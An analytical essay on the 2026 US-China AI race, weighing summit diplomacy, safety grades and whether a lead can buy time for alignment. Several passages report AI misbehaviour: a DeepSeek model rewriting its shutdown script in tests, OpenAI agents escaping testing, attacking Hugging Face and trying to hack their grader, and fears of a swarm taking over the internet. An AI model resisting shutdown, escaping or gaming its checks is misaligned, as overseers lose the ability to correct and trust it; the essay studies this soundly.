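A pact without penalties also barely changes the companies' incentives, so a company with a close rival still has a reason to skimp on safety. Audits could help if they exposed a company that was skimping and it lost customers or staff as a result. They would help less if the pressure to be first was so strong that every company skimped in the same way.

### The hotline and the guardrails

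The United States and China agreed to hold formal talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but Trump sounded unenthusiastic by the time Xi Jinping came to Washington in September. Two days before the summit, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of September 24, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and called for AI to remain under human control.

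At the summit, the two countries nevertheless agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz points out that neither side had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what it would report. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, says the one-page Chinese statement gave few details, but that some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

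A hotline of this kind could prevent disaster if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese power stations. China might take it for an American attack, but American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help China defend itself. This is useful whether or not alignment is solvable, and it slows neither country down. But it does little to support restraint, because two countries holding back together, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would each need to find out quickly when the other speeds up, and a report of an accident usually arrives after the other country has sped up.

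Within a week of the summit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November he sounded more willing again. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, he said they had agreed that at least some minimum guardrails would be good, though they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He told Fox News the same day that both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones. The Chinese embassy's account of the meeting contained no specific new rules (News Made Clear, *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules*, 2026).

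Bessent was more definite the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

The military understanding restricts how the two countries use AI but leaves them free to build AI as capable as they like. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with their competition. It protects against one kind of accident, in which a machine misreads a radar screen and starts a war. Requiring a human to approve each strike gives much less protection against a superintelligence that is trying to bring about a strike and is very good at persuading people.

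The Commerce Department also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A government may sensibly slow its rival while talking to it. It might want a lead so that it has time to be careful, or because it fears what an obedient Chinese AI would do. Restricting chips serves both purposes equally well, so we can't infer from the controls which of these reasons the administration has.

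### China wants control without a slowdown

Of these leaders, Xi came closest to expressing belief in solvability, in his statement in Washington. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep its development "always under human control". By "capability" he seems to mean that people can control AI if they choose to. That would be the weakest form of the belief, that a solution exists in principle. He may have meant even less, because keeping AI's development under human control could simply mean regulating the companies that build it.

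Xi used the belief that AI can be controlled to argue for cooperation. In the safe-first argument, that belief is a reason to build AI first, but a leader can just as easily conclude from it that both sides should control AI together. The conclusion depends on whether he thinks only his own side can control it, and Xi spoke of both sides doing so.

China supports cooperation on AI without supporting a slowdown. In September, according to Curi and Caputo, the Foreign Ministry rejected American companies' calls for a slower pace and warned against "fear-mongering", while urging everyone to promote AI "for good and for all". The ministry thus held both that AI needs joint management and that some people exaggerate its danger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, published an article on threats to human survival, but even that article did not call for slowing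 down.

In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) says he thinks the Chinese government takes many of the risks of AI more seriously than Washington does. He notes that it has pressed employers to slow job losses and built a formal system for regulating AI at home. But the harms he mentions are unemployment, malicious use, cyberattacks and threats to political stability, and he adds that recursive self-improvement doesn't yet appear imminent in China. He describes the official attitude as being that if Americans are worried their own labs are creating something dangerous, they are free to slow down.

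In his account, the Trump administration is running a sprint to superintelligence while China runs a marathon. If he is right, the Chinese government may not fit anywhere in the table. Leaders who don't expect superintelligence for decades have no reason to rush to build a safe one, and little reason to give up ordinary economic growth to prevent an unsafe one. They can sincerely promise to keep AI under human control because they don't expect to give up much by keeping that promise.

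The evidence for this is thin, however. Chinese officials mostly avoid the word "superintelligence" in their statements, possibly because they don't believe in it, because they don't want to alarm anyone, or because Trump has made it his own word for AI. Officials within a government also disagree. Chen Yixin, who asked for a comprehensive security barrier, is the minister of state security, and an economic planner may see AI quite differently.

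Even if the dangerous laboratories are American, China can't treat the problem as only an American one, because it would suffer too if one of them lost control of a superintelligence. A Chinese government that took loss of control seriously would want to help the Americans slow down, for instance by pledging not to overtake them while they did. After the May summit, an institute at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, but such a pledge would go well beyond anything the two governments have announced.

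### A call from Britain

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, stated the common-enemy logic most plainly. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026, he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

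Burnham can say this more easily than Trump or Xi. Britain is unlikely to build the first superintelligence, so it has little to gain from a race and much to lose if the winner makes a mistake. By the earlier calculation, a country with almost no chance of winning should prefer restraint by everyone, even if it thinks alignment will probably succeed. Burnham's warning may only reflect Britain's position, so it doesn't show that he is more pessimistic about alignment than American officials are.

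### What can we infer about their private beliefs?

In the autumn of 2026, American officials were choosing their words for several audiences. Congressional elections were due in November, and state legislators were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because of their noise and their use of water and electricity. ChinaTechNews describes Trump's warnings about China as aimed largely at people who wanted such restrictions or a slowdown. Telling voters that China will win if they block a data centre is an effective argument regardless of what the speaker thinks about alignment.

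Trump sounded friendlier to regulation after the elections than before them. But by then he had also just met Xi, and presidents tend to sound agreeable at summits. On the same trip he promised to block "globalist regulation" of AI, so even his tone had only partly changed.

Both governments were also bargaining. Xi wanted the United States to loosen its chip controls, and Roytburg points out that talk of human control let China present itself as the responsible party. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI organisation that China launched in July, told the UN Security Council that safety must not become an excuse for denying countries technology. Bessent had an incentive to say that America was far ahead and to avoid admitting that American companies might lose control of their own systems.

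Amodei and Altman were asking the administration for common rules, but it also had to think about the money invested in AI. Trump said in November that he wouldn't veto reasonable safeguards but objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value, according to News Made Clear. He may think the danger is small, but a president who thought it was large might still talk this way if he expected a stock market crash to hurt him more.

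A leader's saying "we must win" is only weak evidence that the leader is confident about alignment, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be privately confident or privately worried about alignment. Suppose also that a confident leader would say "we must win" 80% of the time and a worried one 60% of the time, because voters and negotiators reward both for it. Hearing it then raises the chance that the leader is confident from 50% to only 57%.

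Actions that require a leader to give something up are better evidence of what he believes. Suppose a worried leader would accept a binding limit on the speed of his own country's AI companies 30% of the time, and a confident one 5% of the time. If a leader accepted such a limit, the chance that he was worried would rise from 50% to 86%. A refusal would be much weaker evidence, because most worried leaders would refuse too. Nothing that Trump and Xi announced in September or November limits how fast anyone may build AI, so their agreements are about as uninformative as their slogans.

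Some actions cast doubt on the more dramatic statements. The United States still licenses sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, although Bessent says the Chinese have ordered few. A government that literally believed there would be no day after tomorrow if China won would probably not let it buy any advanced chips. Bessent's pursuit of a hotline, on the other hand, is a sign that the administration takes AI accidents more seriously than Trump's posts suggest. Roytburg also sees a gap between its public posture and its private diplomacy. But the administration may want the hotline mainly because of cyberattacks, which would worry it even if it knew nothing about alignment.

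In 2025, Vance said he didn't know whether the United States could pause, an admission that had no obvious benefit for him. If he had been sure that American companies could keep AI under control, he could have said so and avoided the awkward question. He talked about China instead, which suggests that he wasn't relying on confidence in alignment when he defended the race.

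## Is one side likely to build AI more safely?

Anyone who makes the safe-first argument has to claim, roughly, that their own side is better than its rivals at keeping AI under control. When Vance defended the race, he didn't claim that American companies are better at this than Chinese ones.

People who call their side the careful one may mean that it does better safety research, that it takes more precautions when a rival is close, or that it would put an obedient AI to better use. Only the first two concern alignment, because a side's good aims don't help once an AI has escaped.

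A developer can easily lose a lead in alignment research, because its rivals can use any method it publishes, but they don't acquire its willingness to delay a product for three months that way. The premise that one side would build AI more safely therefore depends mostly on what developers do when safety requires them to give something up, which outsiders rarely see.

### How American and Chinese developers compare

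In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven independent experts graded nine AI companies on evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D− and DeepSeek an F. Counting London-based Google DeepMind as American, the five American companies averaged about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

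The American average is clearly higher, but Anthropic and xAI are 2 points apart, almost twice the gap between the two countries' averages. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the main divide was between the top three companies and everyone else, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies. The grades therefore support the claim that Anthropic is more careful than DeepSeek more strongly than the claim that America is more careful than China. A policy that speeds up every American laboratory would also speed up xAI, which scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

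The difference between the countries also depends on what the experts were grading. These averages convert the July letter grades into points and count an F as zero, so they are approximate:

| Area | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
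| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The gap almost disappears for current harms, where the grades depend more on results, such as safety benchmark scores, than on policies and procedures. In most of the other areas, a company that publishes little will do badly even if it is careful in private, and the institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. But current harms are mainly things like misuse and loss of privacy, so similar grades there don't show that Chinese companies would be as good at controlling a superintelligence. The grades for existential safety are more relevant to that. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

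Chinese AI companies disclose little about their safety testing. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch. The companies may have tested others without publishing the results.

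This began to change in the autumn. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model, including outside tests for the most serious risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model, and Alibaba kept its most powerful version closed. Weakening a product is better evidence of care than publishing a document about it, although Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for keeping its best model closed.

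DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but it agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time in tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Anyone can download the model, and the guardrails don't come with it, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for downloaded copies. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, notes that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests, not in ordinary use. He also reports that DeepSeek released the model on August 13 and that Concordia AI published its assessment on November 25, too late to affect the decision to release it.

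These figures don't show that DeepSeek's model is harder to control than American ones, which broke out of their own test environments this year. A shorter list of Chinese incidents wouldn't show that Chinese companies are more careful either, because weaker models are less able to break out. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading models.

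None of the three Chinese companies in the July index had published a full safety framework. DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on December 3. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy covers loss of control, cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and harmful manipulation. A model weaker than the best downloadable models only has to pass the applicable safety tests before DeepSeek makes it downloadable. A more capable model also needs a committee's approval, and DeepSeek promises not to release any model whose risks it judges unacceptable.

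Comparing a new model with what people can already download is a better way to judge the risk of misuse than the risk of losing control of the model, and the same is true of OpenAI's exception for rivals' models. The committee will also consist largely of DeepSeek's own managers and staff. American companies have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its safety advisers, and it could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

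National rules don't show clearly which side is likely to build AI more safely. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, while the main federal agreement with the companies is voluntary. But the American government can act abruptly, as it did in June when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. China added loss of control to its AI Safety Governance Framework in September and has announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. The framework is only a policy document, though, and according to *AI Safety in China #23*, an earlier change to the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements. Strict rules also don't guarantee a careful company. The European Union leads in AI safety regulation, yet the French company Mistral came last in the July index.

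The leading American companies are probably ahead in research on the problems most relevant to superintelligence. Concordia AI reviewed Chinese technical papers and found strong work on making models robust and growing attention to whether they seek power, but less work on interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Chinese priorities may partly explain this. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon.

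### The warnings at OpenAI

American companies also have more evidence against them. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, The New York Times, September 29, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months after the emails, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and attacked the start-up Hugging Face.

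The executives faced the choice that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, between taking a precaution and keeping their place in the race, and they chose speed. OpenAI could have done better without a breakthrough in alignment by watching its models more closely and perhaps releasing them later. Good researchers had noticed the problem, so this was a failure of practice that better research alone would not have prevented.

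Yang's (2026) Chinese summary of the report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, includes OpenAI's response. A spokesman said the company takes every safety report seriously, has slowed some of its AI development and knows it must improve faster. Yang also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and frequent critic, who blamed OpenAI's poor controls and sloppy training but added that other AI companies were not much better.

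The pattern may be wider than one set of emails. The Future of Life Institute found that four of the five American companies in its index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. But two of them have also delayed training for safety reasons since the summer. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) reports that OpenAI wrote in November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. OpenAI, at least, acted only after its models had attacked other organisations.

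### Is openness a sign of care?

A defender of the American companies could reply that we know about these failures because American employees talk to reporters and American companies publish embarrassing results. If executives at a Chinese company had ignored the same warning, the emails might never have become public. On this view, a long record of admitted failures is partly a good sign, and it would be perverse to prefer a company because it admits none.

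The reply has some force. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that a company that reports its failures makes everyone safer but bears the burden itself, and may show attackers where it is weak. A company that does this voluntarily gives something up for safety. Outside scrutiny also lets other people correct mistakes the company would rather not see.

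But scrutiny helps only if somebody acts on it in time. OpenAI's employees noticed the problem months before the attacks, and the public found out afterwards. American companies can also be secretive even though American society is open. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three former employees think OpenAI fired them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information. If the employees are right, OpenAI was weakening one of the checks that make American openness valuable.

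Openness is therefore modest evidence that American developers are more careful. It is stronger evidence that their mistakes will come to light, which is useful unless a mistake kills everyone.

### When each side thinks it is the careful one

People in both the United States and China can find support for thinking the other country is reckless. In the United States, *Red Lines (2026)*, a report on the security risks of China's advanced AI, calls Chinese systems "a serious and growing threat". In China, *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), a story by the state news agency Xinhua carried in The Beijing News (新京报), is about David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's risk framework. He wrote after resigning that the company hurried from one release to the next without being as careful as he thought it should be. The story also mentions a departing Anthropic researcher who said competition was winning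 out over safety at Anthropic and its rivals.

Suppose each of two countries thinks it would have an 80% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it took its time, and that its rival would have a 50% chance. Each expects the other to build one regardless. A race would reduce these chances by a fifth, to 64% and 40%, and each side would be equally likely to win. Both countries therefore race, because each calculates that racing gives the world a 52% chance of staying in control, while dropping out gives it 50%, since the rival would then build alone and without hurry.

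If the two countries are equally careful and the true figure is 65% for each, the race still gives the world a 52% chance, but the chance would have been 65% if either had dropped out. Together they made the world much more dangerous, even though each cared about the risk and sincerely thought it was making the world slightly safer.

This error is hard for a developer to notice. A developer's staff know about every precaution they have taken, but they hear about a rival mainly when something goes wrong there. Those who think the company is too reckless tend to leave. The developer also has a financial incentive to judge itself favourably. Basu describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No developer has controlled a superintelligence,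 so nobody can check these judgments against a record of success.

### The most optimistic developer goes first

Even if no developer is biased, the most optimistic one can end up settling the decision. This happens when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts if they judge it worthwhile. The most optimistic person is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

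Suppose five developers agree that building a superintelligence is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below 10%. The true chance is 20%. Their estimates are 8%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 32%, which average to the true figure. Four developers would hold back, but the one who estimates 8% would build it.

If each developer has an independent 15% chance of wrongly putting the risk below 10%, the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 56%. With ten developers it is about 80%. If the five agreed to proceed only when at least three judged the risk low enough, the chance of proceeding by mistake would fall below 3%. Bostrom and his co-authors favour this kind of remedy, in which people defer to the group instead of each acting on their own judgment.

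A developer could also correct for the curse by itself. Suppose it starts with no idea whether building is safe enough, and any developer's judgment is right 85% of the time. If it judges that building is safe enough, it should be 85% confident in that judgment. If it then learns that four others independently reached the opposite conclusion, its confidence should fall to about 0.5%.

Real developers' judgments are not independent, since they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of going ahead wrongly would be only 15%, but voting wouldn't reduce it. Developers would also find it hard to learn what the others really think, because a company that keeps building may believe it is safe or may just want the money.

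Someone making the safe-first argument could accept all this and say that, since the most optimistic developer will build anyway, a more careful one should get there first. To do that, the careful developer must move faster than a rival that sees less reason to wait, and it must be right about which of them is the optimist. A leading developer should seriously consider that it may be ahead because it worried less than the others.

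### Would sharing safety methods help?

A developer that is better at alignment could share its methods with its rival instead of trying to beat it. In Tan's model, this would shrink the extra incentive to go first. If the developer has an 80% chance of building AI safely and its rival has a 50% chance, sharing a method that raises the rival's chance to 70% would cut that incentive by two-thirds.

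Some sharing already happens. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, advised on an international AI safety report (Bengio, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes research on assessing the risk of losing control. Thorbecke reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said AI systems capable of improving themselves will require international cooperation to "guarantee the safety for not just one country".

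The usual objection to sharing safety methods is that they can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer, grew partly out of alignment research and helped make chatbots commercially successful. A method for keeping an AI agent on task would make the agent safer and also more useful to an army. An American company that shared such a method might help a Chinese rival catch up.

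Whether this matters depends on what the company fears. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning the race and an 80% chance of controlling what it builds, while its rival has only a 50% chance of control. The chance that the winner keeps control is then 68%. If sharing the company's control method raises the rival's figure to 70%, the world is safer even if the rival is certain to win. If sharing raises it only to 55% and increases the rival's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, the overall chance of control falls to 65%, and the company should keep the method to itself.

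Developers can choose what to share with this in mind. A test for whether a model will resist being shut down does little to help a rival build a better model. The same is true of a report on how an agent got past its monitors, once the developer has fixed the weakness. Sharing a new training method is riskier. Zhang and Du argue that the United States could cooperate on safety without having to trust China, give it access to advanced models, or slow down.

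Better methods could also encourage a rival to build something more dangerous, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. And someone who mainly fears what the Chinese government would do with an obedient AI has a reason not to help it build one. But a company that says it must win because its rival is careless should want that rival to be more careful. If the company withholds a method that would do little except make the rival's AI safer, it probably isn't worried about carelessness.

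## Can being ahead be turned into safety?

A developer that is better at alignment than its rivals still needs time to do the work. In the safe-first argument, its lead provides that time. The developer gets ahead, stops or slows down before its AI becomes too dangerous, works on alignment, and only then builds a superintelligence.

Suppose a developer has a nine-month lead and the safety tax is six months, meaning that making the system safe takes six months longer than building it without the safety work. The developer can do all the safety work and still finish three months before its rival. But if its lead is really four months, it would finish the safety work two months after the rival finishes. It then has to skip some of that work, let the rival finish first, or find a way to slow the rival down.

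The developer has to plan without knowing its lead or the safety tax. Suppose its lead is equally likely to be 4, 9 or 14 months, and the safety tax is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 12 months, whatever the lead. The lead is too short in a third of cases, even though it averages nine months and the tax averages seven.

A developer's lead also shrinks as it spends time on safety. If a developer with a nine-month lead spends six months making one system safe, it has three left for the next, which may be harder to align. Unless it can extend its lead again, it can do the full safety work on only one system without falling behind.

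### Amodei's plan for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The second was the behavior of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. They worked together on attacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

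His plan for pacing has three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever other companies did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
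3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. The second step greatly affects how much time is available. A company that slows down alone can use only its lead over its closest competitor, which may be another American company a few weeks behind. If all the companies in democracies slow down together, they can use their lead over China.

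Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had even an extra year or two before models became critically capable and used it for alignment.

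But in Bauschard's summary of Amodei's position, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, or the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants to lengthen the lead as well. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Chinese critics complained that he wanted cooperation and containment at the same time.

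The first two steps seem unlikely to provide the year or two that Amodei hopes for. If the lead is eight months, that is the most they can provide, and using all of it would leave the United States level with China just as the most dangerous work began. The rest of the time has to come from a longer lead or from an agreement with China.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead. On that view, even a leader who used its lead wisely would need more time for safety work than the lead provides.

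### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates put the lead at less than a year. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on copying.

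Other estimates, which compare performance, make the race look closer. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year but fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. A gap of 3% could still mean a delay of many months, because the last few points on a test may be the hardest to gain. Comparisons of released models also leave out any models that companies in either country are keeping private.

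For anyone planning a slowdown, the current gap between American and Chinese models may matter less than how it would change. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suggest asking how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

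Suppose China is six months behind and the American companies stop. If China's progress depends on nobody else, it catches up in six months. If a third of its speed comes from American models and chips, and the United States cuts off both, it takes nine months. Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because it works best when there is a better model to copy. A rival could therefore catch up with a paused leader quickly and then slow down. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter post, goes further and raises the question of whether the United States could slow down alone, on the view that no other country can produce a frontier model.

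Distillation already happens on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic also set out two scenarios for 2028. If Washington stops distillation and closes the gaps in its controls on chips and cloud computing, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. If it doesn't, Chinese companies come close to parity. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial reason to favour the measures it recommends, but the difference between the scenarios is a useful indication of how much policy might change the lead.

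Theft could remove the lead much faster. Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and catch up overnight. Parrack writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government. A developer that wants to use its lead for alignment should therefore probably use part of it to improve security first.

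Parrack is nevertheless optimistic about slowing down, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to it, but Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast. On that estimate, if the American company slowed down until the Chinese company caught up and then returned to full speed, it would rebuild a lead of almost 11 months in a year, measured by how long the Chinese company would take to make the same progress.

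The advantage would also be useful if the two countries stayed level. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack argues that the United States could then field several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker.

This is a better answer to the fear of an obedient Chinese AI than to the fear of losing control. Seventeen times as many AI workers could be decisive in a war, but they would offer little protection against an escaped superintelligence if they were weaker than it or not properly aligned. Rebuilding a lead at full speed also means hurrying at the stage when the leader meant to be careful. But Parrack's point that haste can waste time applies to both fears. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled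 release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might have delayed it little or not at all.

### Does alignment research need faster AI progress?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against every country's interest, including the likely winner's. They define racing as making speed the main aim of a country's AI policy to reach AGI before anyone else. They identify four assumptions behind this policy: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or will.

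They accept all four at first and argue that racing would still be too dangerous. Like Katzke and Futerman, they fear loss of control, an attack by a rival, and the misuse of an obedient AI. They add two more dangers, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each follow instructions. These dangers rest on different assumptions, and some could arise long after the first AGI, so a leader that uses its head start to solve alignment has dealt with only part of the problem.

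But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede to those who favor racing that alignment research may depend on progress in AI itself. One reason is that researchers need powerful systems to study, which Anthropic gave in 2023 as a reason for building large models. The other is that AI systems may become alignment researchers themselves. If so, slowing AI would slow alignment research too, and the extra time would be worth less than it seems.

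The point is weaker if AI speeds up all research equally. Suppose that at the present pace superintelligence is two years away and a reliable way to align it is four years away. If AI researchers make both kinds of work ten times faster, superintelligence arrives in about ten weeks and the alignment method in about 21. The developer still reaches superintelligence with the alignment work half done, and now has less time to notice the problem. The developer gains only if AI helps alignment more than capabilities, or if it moves its AI researchers from capabilities to alignment, which also slows capabilities work.

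A company may find it hard to move resources to safety work. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human and use it to align stronger systems. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it had not kept a promise to give this work 20% of its computing power.

Alignment research's dependence on powerful models affects when a developer should slow down. Suppose a developer can delay for six months in total, and a month of alignment research on the last models before superintelligence is worth three months on today's. Six months of research at the end would then be worth 18 months now, so the developer should save its delay for then. While models are too weak to show the failures that matter, moving quickly sacrifices little safety and may build a lead. Once models do show those failures, each month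 of delay becomes much more valuable, which is a reason to slow down in the final stretch.

Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that the change happened sometime between 2023 and 2026. If he is right that current models already give researchers a lot to study, the need for better models is no longer a strong reason to hurry.

Saving the whole delay for the very end would be risky, because nobody knows exactly where the end is. A developer that plans to stop one model before superintelligence may stop too late, especially if each system is helping to build the next. The most capable systems are also the most dangerous to study and the most attractive to steal. And if they do the alignment research, people have to trust the work of systems whose alignment is in doubt. A sensible developer would probably stop somewhat earlier than the simple calculation implies.

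Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. They doubt that any opponent is, and think a country can influence its opponents through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. If a leader moves fast early to build a lead, and this persuades a rival that otherwise wouldn't have raced to do so, the leader may reach the final stage with less time than if it had gone slowly.

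### What does the winner do next?

A leader that builds a superintelligence it can control still has to protect everyone from careless latecomers. If their projects carry a 5% risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over ten years is about 40%. Stopping the latecomers may take a decisive strategic advantage, especially if one of them is a nuclear power.

Rivals can foresee the advantage that a lead would bring, and may act first. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that major powers "will not sit idly by" if they think an adversary is developing a technology that could give it such an advantage. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American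 interests or disrupt the AI projects.

*Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that winning would be a major blunder for the United States even if the American superintelligence were certain to stay under control. It asks American readers to imagine that China's public models are about six months ahead, that informants report rumours of much better ones nearly finished, and that Beijing refuses to discuss AI governance.

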